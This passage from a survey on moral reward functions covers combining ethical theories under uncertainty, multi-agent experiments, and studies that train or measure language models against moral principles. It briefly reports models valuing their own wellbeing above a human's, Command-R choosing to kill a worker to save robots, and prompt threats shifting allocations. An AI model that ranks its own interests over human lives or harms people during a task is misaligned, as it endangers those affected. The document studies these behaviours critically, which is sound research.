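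The equality reward looked better than in the earlier experiment. Equality was highest in the population with a majority of equality agents, although it stayed below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The selfish agent in that population cooperated nearly 40% of the time. With a utilitarian majority, the selfish agent cooperated about 10% of the time by the later part of training, and in most other populations it hardly cooperated at all. Utilitarian and kindness majorities still produced the most cooperation overall, at about 70%. These comparisons show how much a moral reward's results depend on the other agents in the population, which a designer usually can't control.

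### Combining theories by credence

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right can combine several. Under this moral uncertainty, the designer divides their confidence among the theories, and each theory's share is called its credence. Under the simplest rule, maximising expected choice-worthiness, the designer multiplies each theory's score for an act by that theory's credence and adds up the results.

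Suppose theory A counts survivors, so in Transplant it gives 5 for operating and 1 for refraining. Theory B gives −1 for killing and 0 for refraining. If the agent has credence 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, operating scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2.6 and refraining scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the agent operates. Multiplying all of B's numbers by 10 doesn't change B's recommendations, but operating then scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1 while refraining still scores 0.6, so the agent refrains. The verdict changes once the multiplier exceeds 6.

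Adding a constant to all of B's scores would not matter, because it would raise both acts' scores equally. The only problem is setting an exchange rate between a unit of A and a unit of B, as it was when comparing welfare between people. This is probably harder here, because two people have brains and lives in common, while a count of survivors and a ban on killing have no obvious common measure.

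Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, note that one could try to infer the exchange rate from what experts would do in such cases. For example, someone with the credences above who would refuse to operate must count B's unit at more than six times its original size. A designer who set the rate this way could not then test the combined function against the same intuitions.

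Ecoffet and Lehman instead start from "proportional say", the principle that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its units. Theories that share a scale, such as two versions of utilitarianism that both count lives, can first be added together. For the rest, Ecoffet and Lehman propose two methods and test them on trolley problems in a grid world.

### Variance normalisation

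The first remedy for incomparable units is to rescale every theory so that its scores vary equally. For each state *s*, the agent calculates how far the value of each action *a* lies from the average $\mu_i(s)$ for all actions under theory *i*. It divides this by $\sigma_i$, the typical size of such differences across the states the agent encounters, and weights the result by the credence $C_i$:

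$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i \frac{C_i}{\sigma_i}\,\big[Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)\big]$$

The agent takes the action with the highest score.

If Transplant were the only case, theory A would give +1 to acting and −1 to refraining, and theory B would do the reverse. Acting would score 0.2 and refraining −0.2, whatever B's units. With one case and two options, the option favored by the theory with the higher credence always wins.

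With more than one case, the verdict also depends on how much is at stake in each. Suppose the agent equally often meets a case in which killing one person would save two others instead of five. Theory A then gives 2 for acting and 1 for not acting, while B still gives −1 and 0. The typical difference is now 1.46 for A and 0.5 for B. Acting scores 0.42 in the first case and −0.19 in the second, so the agent kills to save five but not to save two. Many people would reject the first verdict, but it reflects the high credence in A.

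This method makes a verdict depend on unrelated cases. If the agent's other case involved killing one person to save a hundred, the typical difference for theory A would be about 35, and acting in the original case would score −0.37. The agent would then let the five die because it sometimes deals with larger disasters, which is hard to justify on any moral theory.

In a sequence of choices, each theory's values must also account for the other theories' influence on later steps. Under total welfare, for example, waiting at the floodgate is worth 35.5 if the agent will divert the water later, but only 25 if a duty-based theory will determine the choice by then. Ordinary Q-learning would calculate each theory's values as if that theory alone determined every later choice. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore train each theory's values on what the combined policy does next.

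### Voting

In their second method, Nash voting, a separate learner votes on behalf of each theory. Every learner starts a run with the same budget of votes and can spend them for or against any action at any step. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. The units a theory uses for its rewards don't affect the result, because every learner has the same budget.

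The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting rule of this kind that doesn't use chance must sometimes violate one of two conditions, unless one theory always gets its way. The Pareto condition requires that the agent never pick an option when every theory ranks some other option higher. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding an option never make the agent switch from one existing option to another. Ecoffet and Lehman show that variance normalisation satisfies the Pareto condition. They suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting satisfies independence instead.

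#### What went wrong in the trolley problems

**Nash voting was insensitive to the stakes in single trolley problems.** In the standard case, the agent could turn a switch to kill one person instead of *X* people. The utilitarian theory gave −1 for switching and −*X* for doing nothing, and the duty-based theory gave −1 for switching and 0 for doing nothing. The theory with the higher credence always won, although one would expect a large *X* to make switching more likely. Each theory's learner used its whole voting budget on its preferred action because there was no later decision to save votes for. When Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent two trolley problems in a row, with an unknown *X* in the second, the learners saved some votes if the first *X* was small. Variance normalisation was sensitive to the stakes even with one problem per run.

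In another version of the trolley problem, the agent could push a large man (scored −1 by the utilitarian theory and −4 by the duty-based one), turn a switch towards two people (−2 and −1), or do nothing (−*X* and 0). Turning the switch is neither theory's best option, but it is a tolerable second choice under both. Nash voting almost never chose it, unless the learners had trained without knowing which theory they would face. Variance normalisation chose it when the credences were similar. If *X* is 5 and this is the only case, it chooses the switch for any utilitarian credence between 25% and 75%.

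**Under variance normalisation, an option that both theories ranked last changed the agent's choices.** Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the standard case, worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the duty-based one. The agent never took this action, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many situations where it had previously turned the switch. The new option greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian scores, which shrinks the normalised difference between one death and *X* deaths. If *X* is 5 and this is the only case, the utilitarian credence needed for switching rises from 50% to about 89%. Adding the action did not affect Nash voting. In this example a designer could delete the doomsday action because both theories rank it last, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work in more complicated cases.

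Nash voting was also hard to train, and in some cases there may be no stable outcome for the learners to reach. Ecoffet and Lehman worry that a learner might create emergencies for rival theories to exhaust their votes, but they did not test whether this happens.

Choosing a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, avoids Arrow's result but causes other problems. Suppose one theory scores three acts 0, 99 and 100, and another scores them 100, 99 and 0. A random choice of theory never selects the second act, which almost fully satisfies both. An agent that chooses this way can also end up acting on dangerous fringe theories. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours shutting down the internet for ever, an agent that draws a theory afresh for each of 1,000 decisions has a 63% chance of doing so.

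Of these methods, variance normalisation seems the most useful, because it allows compromise and takes account of stakes. A designer who uses it should check that adding or removing options and cases doesn't change the verdict. None of the methods provides a way to set the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's own beliefs or a survey of the people affected, and these could produce very different agents.

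### Averaging principles in a berry harvest

In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) tested PriENE, a simpler way of combining principles, in a simulated harvest. Agents moved around a grid and gathered berries, which they could eat or throw to others. Each agent could pick only one colour of berry, and some colours were more plentiful, so some agents were better off from the start. Each of the 1,000 runs lasted until every agent had died or 200 steps had passed.

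After each action, a PriENE agent checks whether total welfare, the welfare of the worst-off agent and equality have each improved, worsened or stayed the same. Each check produces a positive, negative or neutral signal. The agent averages the three signals and adds the result to its ordinary reward, which represents egoism. Woodgate and Ajmeri compared a society of such agents with societies whose agents followed a single principle:

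| Society | Total berries | Fewest berries held by one agent | Inequality (lower is better) | Length of run | Most berries held by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 69.12 | 2.06 | 0.43 | 95.08 | 35.48 |
| Utilitarian | 77.14 | 1.96 | 0.48 | 100.55 | 42.90 |
| Maximin | 79.51 | 2.09 | 0.42 | 106.20 | 37.95 |
| Egalitarian | 65.82 | 3.23 | 0.38 | 94.83 | 29.28 |
| PriENE | 78.64 | 2.81 | 0.37 | 106.85 | 35.00 |

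PriENE beat each moral principle on that principle's own measure. It had less inequality than the egalitarian society, a higher minimum than the maximin society and a higher total than the utilitarian one. But the egalitarian society had the highest minimum, and the maximin society had the highest total. Some gaps are tiny, such as 0.37 against 0.38 for inequality. Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and report only averages, so chance could explain the smallest differences.

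Oddly, agents following one principle did worse by its measure than agents following several. This is probably because the single-principle agents were not really maximising their principle. They all kept the egoistic reward, and the moral signal reflected only whether things had improved, not by how much. The maximin signal may also have been neutral most of the time, because few actions affect the worst-off agent, while almost any change in someone's berries affects equality. An agent that learns from several signals gets more guidance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that combining signals helps learning than that a combination of principles is morally better than one.

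Because PriENE uses only the direction of each change, no principle can dominate the others through its choice of units. But PriENE also ignores how large the changes are, much like Nash voting in the single trolley problem. Suppose an action leaves the richest agent with two more berries and the poorest with one fewer. Total welfare rises, while the minimum and equality fall, so with signals of +1 or −1 the average is −1/3. The average is the same if the richest agent gains eleven berries and the poorest loses ten.

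## Language models trained on, or measured against, moral reward functions

The simulated agents in earlier sections started with no preferences and learned everything from their rewards. A large language model, by contrast, picks up habits from human writing and its developer's training before anyone gives it a moral reward function. Researchers have tried to change those habits with such functions and have also measured the habits against them.

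### Training on calculated best moves

Lu and colleagues first had the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o play van Leeuwen and Alger's 18 games. It cooperated far more than people do, almost regardless of the payoffs. Describing it in the prompt as self-interested or as moral did not make it respond consistently to payoffs. Without any special training, two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, hardly ever cooperated.

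Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o, training each further on a small set of 400 examples. The examples were all Prisoner's Dilemmas of the same sequential kind as in the 18 games. The "rational" copy learned from the best moves of a player who cares only about their own expected payoff. The "moral" copy learned from the best moves of *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5, who gives equal weight to that payoff and the universalised payoff.

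In one example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player gets 34. The calculation assumes that the second player cooperates 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% after defection, the average expectations of people in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment. A rational first player can expect 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting, so the right answer is to cooperate. The training example contains both this working and the answer, and the model learns to imitate them. The utility function is used only to determine the answers in the training examples, so the model never receives a reward.

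| Behaviour, averaged over six games of each type | People | GPT-4o | Rational copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates as first player | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates with a cooperator | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: gives money back | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

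In the Prisoner's Dilemma, second players changed much as intended. The moral copy made a sensible exception in the game where mutual cooperation gives each player 45 and a lone defector gets 90 while the other player gets 10. There, it cooperated with a cooperator only 32% of the time. Universalisation does not favour cooperating in that game, because players average 50 if every second player exploits a cooperating first player, but only 45 if everyone cooperates.

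The rational copy did worse as first player. In the same game, it estimated that the other player would cooperate about half the time, whether the copy cooperated or defected. By those estimates, cooperating was worth 27.5 points and defecting about 50, yet the copy always cooperated. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many games in which cooperating first was the right answer.

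In the other two games, neither copy followed its utility function. A self-interested player in the trust game should never give money back, since keeping it always pays more. In the ultimatum game, neither utility function includes envy, so both copies should accept any split that earns them more than refusing. When accepting earned 15 points and refusing earned 10, the rational copy never accepted and the moral copy accepted 2% of the time. Before training, GPT-4o accepted 54% of these offers. The copies seem to have learned how to play one game, with some side effects, rather than the function that generated the answers.

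Fitting van Leeuwen and Alger's formula to the choices gives similar results. The moral copy's weight on universalisation rose from 0.05 to 0.41, close to the target of 0.5, but that copy also had a guilt weight of 0.44, where the target was 0. The rational copy's weight on universalisation rose to 0.17, although its target was 0.

#### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues next asked about self-driving cars, using questions from a 2016 survey. In one question, a car carrying the respondent and either a family member or a co-worker must sacrifice them to save 20 pedestrians. On a scale from 0 to 100, the moral copy rated its willingness to buy a car that would do this at 66 with a family member on board and 67 with a co-worker. The rational copy rated its willingness at 20 with a family member and 87.5 with a co-worker.

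They take the moral copy's steady answers as a sign of Kantian consistency. But the original GPT-4o gave 66 and 71, so the training may have changed little. The rational copy's answers are also odd for an egoist, because they showed almost no interest in a car that always protects its passengers, even though the copy was supposed to be one of them.

In the last test, two copies acted as competing firms, setting prices for 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit and the other stressed undercutting the rival.

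| Pair of firms | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, competition prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Rational copies | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral copies | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Lu and colleagues describe the moral copies' low prices as consistent with universalisation, but the formula implies the opposite. If both firms charge the same price, each earns most at 1.93, so asking "what if we both did this?" pushes prices up. With κ = 0.5, the equilibrium price for a single round is about 1.71, well above the competitive level. The formula counts only the firms' payoffs, not those of the customers, who gain from low prices. The moral copies may have learned a general tendency towards restraint that is not in the utility function. With only three runs for each pair and prompt, the differences could also be partly due to chance.

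### Rewards from written principles

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a model with actual rewards outside the setting of games. They used 680 two-option dilemmas that human annotators had found ambiguous. In one, the choice is whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who cannot fight now but soon will.

Nobody calculated the consequences of either option. Instead, An and Du gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4, a description of utilitarian, duty-based or virtue-based reasoning and asked it to reason that way and pick an option. For the soldier, it chose killing as a utilitarian and refusing under the other two. These choices then determined the reward:

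- An answer earns 3 points for picking the option that Claude picked under the target theory, −1 for picking the other option and −3 for being unclear.
- It earns another 0.3 points for each word it uses from a list associated with the theory, up to a maximum of 2.

A correct answer with none of the listed words therefore earns 3 points, while a wrong answer full of them earns 1. The cap prevents the model from scoring best by using the listed words alone, though a correct answer can still gain two points by including them without the reasoning.

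They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, separately on each theory. The model wrote four answers to each dilemma, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. They used only dilemmas on which the three theories disagreed, 119 for training and 50 others for testing.

#### What the scores of 0.964 and 0.657 mean

On the test cases, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the duty-based score from 0.207 to 0.657. These are not shares of correct answers. If $s^f$ is the share of cases in which the model picks the option that theory *f* favours, its score for that theory is

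$$\tilde{s}^f = \frac{e^{s^f/\tau}}{\sum_{f'} e^{s^{f'}/\tau}}$$

The scores for the three theories always add up to 1, and a low temperature τ exaggerates the differences between them. With τ = 0.1, for example, a model that picked the utilitarian option in 80% of cases, the duty-based one in 42% and the virtue-based one in 38% would have a utilitarian score of 0.964. With τ = 1, no model could score above 0.58. The figures show that the model moved towards each of the two theories, but they don't measure how often it followed them.

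The scores are also the best each model reached on the test cases themselves at any point in training. This matters most for the duty-based model, which peaked halfway through and then got worse.

Training on virtue ethics lowered the virtue score from its initial 0.586. An and Du think the model already leaned towards virtue, so it had little left to learn. That does not explain why the score fell. Perhaps Claude's verdicts about what a good person would do follow a less regular pattern, which would be harder to learn from 119 examples.

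#### How an interpreted principle differs from a formula

In MoralReason, the reward comes from a written principle that a model interprets. Developers use related methods on a much larger scale. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges which of two answers better fits a written principle, and training rewards the kind of answer it prefers. Lu and colleagues compare their method with OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety policies.

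The main advantage of a written principle is that a language model can apply it to many kinds of cases. A model can apply "produce the most good" directly to the wounded soldier, assisted suicide, or a broken promise. To apply a formula for total welfare to the soldier's case, someone must first supply the number of people he might kill, the probability that he will, and a value for each death.

But nobody then knows which numbers Claude relied on, if any. A utilitarian might refuse to kill the soldier because the enemy would start killing the prisoners it holds. If the verdict came from a formula, people who disagreed could dispute the probability assigned to that outcome. Claude gives only a written rationale, which may not be what produced its verdict. The verdict may also change if someone rewords the case or replaces the model, while a formula with the same inputs always gives the same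 number.

Interpreted principles are also less useful for testing a moral theory against intuitions. The interpreter learned about ethics from human writing, which is full of human intuitions. If its "utilitarian" verdicts match what people think, the reason may be that those intuitions influenced how it applied the theory.

### Telling a model which duties come first

CORDA, Singh and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, tests how well models apply priorities that someone else has set. It has 90 dilemmas about trolleys, medicine, scarce resources, animals, robots and personal conflicts. Models answer each dilemma once without guidance and once with a ranked list of rules, which might put avoiding direct physical harm to humans first and minimising the number of humans harmed second. Singh and colleagues used the four priority orders from MoralityGym and scored the answers with the same weights.

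They tested ten small and medium-sized models: Google's Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3n; Mistral Small and Mistral Nemo; OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B; Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B; Meta's Llama 3.1 8B; NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano; and Cohere's Command-R 7B. They note that larger, more advanced models may behave differently.

Without guidance, nine of the ten models scored highest under an order that puts avoiding direct harm first, and the tenth, Llama, scored highest under the order that puts minimising total harm to humans first. This comparison is weak evidence because some orders are easier to satisfy than others, and Singh and colleagues warn against comparing scores between them.

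In over 90% of runs, each of the ten models chose to turn a switch that would save five people but kill one. When saving the five required pushing someone instead, nine of the models chose to do nothing in most runs, even when told to prioritize minimizing total harm. The models chose even less often to throw someone out of a lifeboat or take a healthy patient's organs for transplant. The numbers of people saved and killed are the same in all four cases, so the models apparently respond to how direct the harm is, much as people do.

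With guidance, most models scored between 0.87 and 0.99 when the priority was avoiding direct harm, and between 0.72 and 0.93 when it was minimising total harm. Singh and colleagues conclude that models recognise a prohibition more easily than they compare total harms. This is plausible, but a model can satisfy a prohibition on direct harm by doing nothing, even if it doesn't understand the rule. GPT-OSS refused to answer 19% of the time, and the benchmark counts a refusal as doing nothing.

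#### Cases that instructions do not correct

For each combination of a model, a dilemma and a priority order, Singh and colleagues checked whether the model's usual choice was the best one under that order. Depending on the model, the choice was best without guidance in 24–28% of combinations and became best with guidance in another 47–60%. It was still not the best with guidance in the remaining combinations, which ranged from 14.0% for Mistral Small to 27.4% for Command-R.

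These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. Half of the combinations put direct harm first. If nine of the models followed such an order by default, they should have been right without guidance in about half of all combinations, not a quarter. And if guidance corrected around half of the choices, the average score should probably have risen by more than 0.013 to 0.050, though many of the corrections may have concerned low-ranked rules, which have very little weight in the score.

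One of the uncorrected cases also shows the danger of letting a model interpret a principle. In a burning high-rise, someone can push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots. The instructions ranked preventing harm to humans above preventing harm to robots. Command-R chose to push the worker because the robots could "continue to assist in future human rescues". If a developer had used this model to assign rewards according to the same instructions, it would have rewarded killing the worker.

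A model's refusal to follow an order can be acceptable. Many people would want a hospital's model to refuse to harvest a patient's organs, whatever priorities its prompt contained. Singh and colleagues accept that deployed systems need safeguards that users cannot override, and present CORDA as a diagnostic tool. It measures how far a model departs from a given principle, but someone still has to decide whether the model or the principle is wrong.

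### Inferring a model's own exchange rates

Instead of giving models a principle, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out what function already describes their choices. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Each outcome *x* then received an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, chosen to fit the answers:

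$$P(\text{choose } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the better one 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% when Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to random answers. Larger models were generally more predictable, and the largest had preference cycles in under 1% of sampled triples.

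To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

*N* lives in one country are worth *M* lives in another if the two curves give them equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o's exchange rate was about ten American lives to one Japanese life. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* reports a rate of about 20 American lives to one Nigerian life. GPT-4o also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

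#### Comparison with equal weight

Under a principle that weights every life equally, utility is the number of lives, so every exchange rate should be 1. How far a model's rates depart from 1 depends partly on the slope of its utility curves. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same slope *a*, and one Japanese life has 1 unit more utility than one American life. The exchange rate is then $e^{1/a}$, which is about 1.6 American lives per Japanese life with a slope of 2 and about 10 with a slope of 0.43. A model whose utilities rise little with the number of lives will therefore have extreme exchange rates even if it only slightly favours one country. This insensitivity to numbers is also a serious fault under the equal-weight principle, but it is a different fault from national bias.

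The logarithm also affects choices under risk. If a model's utility is ln *N* and it maximises expected utility, it is indifferent between saving ten people for certain and a coin toss between saving one and saving a hundred. With an equal-weight function, it would choose the coin toss, which saves 50.5 people on average.

#### Doubts about the question

Critics have objected that the models may be judging which of two pieces of news is better, since the question does not ask them to choose whom to save. News that a patient was saved in a country with poor hospitals might be more surprising, and so better, even to someone who values all lives equally.

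One critic reran the published code with a question that spelled out who would die under each option. GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The paper's first author replied that the question was meant to be about states of the world, and added that the rates came much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering. The bias did not disappear, but because the rates changed so much, there is little reason to treat "ten to one" as a fact about GPT-4o.

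Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested the effect of context more systematically. They presented the same choices inside four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script) and also on their own. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model compared every pair of 50 outcomes 100 times in total.

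The broad ranking of outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. The monetary value of a life typically varied by a factor of 1.9.

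Some of this variation is noise, since the highest of five estimates will exceed the lowest even if nothing changed. The average difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. But in one case, the context changed a ranking that matters for safety. In a school essay, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other contexts.

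Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a different utility function for each context. A designer who wants to know how far a model departs from equal weight should therefore measure the departure in the setting where the model will be used, and report a range.

#### Replication, and the gap between choices and behaviour

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic method with seven newer models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-Plus. The outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and policies. Fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. These newer models therefore show the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found in models from 2024.

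However, the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, since the preferences did not work as incentives. This weakens the case for calling them values. Mazeika and colleagues had tested something similar with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But these were still answers to questions, and a model that answers consistently may not act on the same preferences when given a task.

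All of these models date from before the second half of 2026, and the most recent ones, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are not the largest in their families. The strongest models at the end of 2026 could therefore have quite different exchange rates.

### Models that share out work

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied how language models distribute benefits. Each of 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier, handed out questions one at a time to 12 smaller language models representing members of a community. Receiving a question counted as a benefit, like getting work. If the recipient answered wrongly, the question went to another recipient. The experiment had 63 rounds of 50 questions, and in each round the same recipients tended to be good at most of the questions.

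The score multiplies fairness by efficiency:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{Gini}) \times \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{cost}}$$

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the allocator shared out the questions, from 0 for equal shares to nearly 1 if one recipient gets everything. The cost depends on the length of the answers. Shi and colleagues compared the models with some simple rules:

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
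|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: choose among the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025), the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.525 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort), the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

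Fifteen of the 20 models did worse than random choice. Conversational skill did not help Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which were near the top of a popular chatbot ranking. The task was somewhat harder than it looks because the models could see only the three most recent turns of the history.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency, but their results do not really support this. No model achieved even 60% of the efficiency of the rule designed for efficiency, so the models created inequality with little gain in efficiency. Efficiency also differs from welfare here. If each question benefits whoever receives it, total welfare is the number of questions handed out, which hardly depends on who gets them. It would be slightly higher with weak recipients, because each wrong answer leads to another assignment. A utilitarian who cared only about the recipients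 would therefore have no reason to favour the strong ones.

The ranking of the rules also depends on the weight given to fairness. The score gives both factors an exponent of 1, but if the exponent on fairness were below about 0.85, the rule that favours efficient recipients would outscore the rule that shares questions equally. Shi and colleagues multiplied the factors so that an allocator could not score well by ignoring one goal, but the efficiency rule nearly ignores fairness and still outscores every model.

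The models' choices were easy to shift. Limiting the length of their answers made them share less equally, while threats or offers of reward in the prompt made them share more equally and less efficiently. Under a fixed welfare function, the best allocation would be the same with or without the threat, because a threat to the allocator does not affect the recipients.
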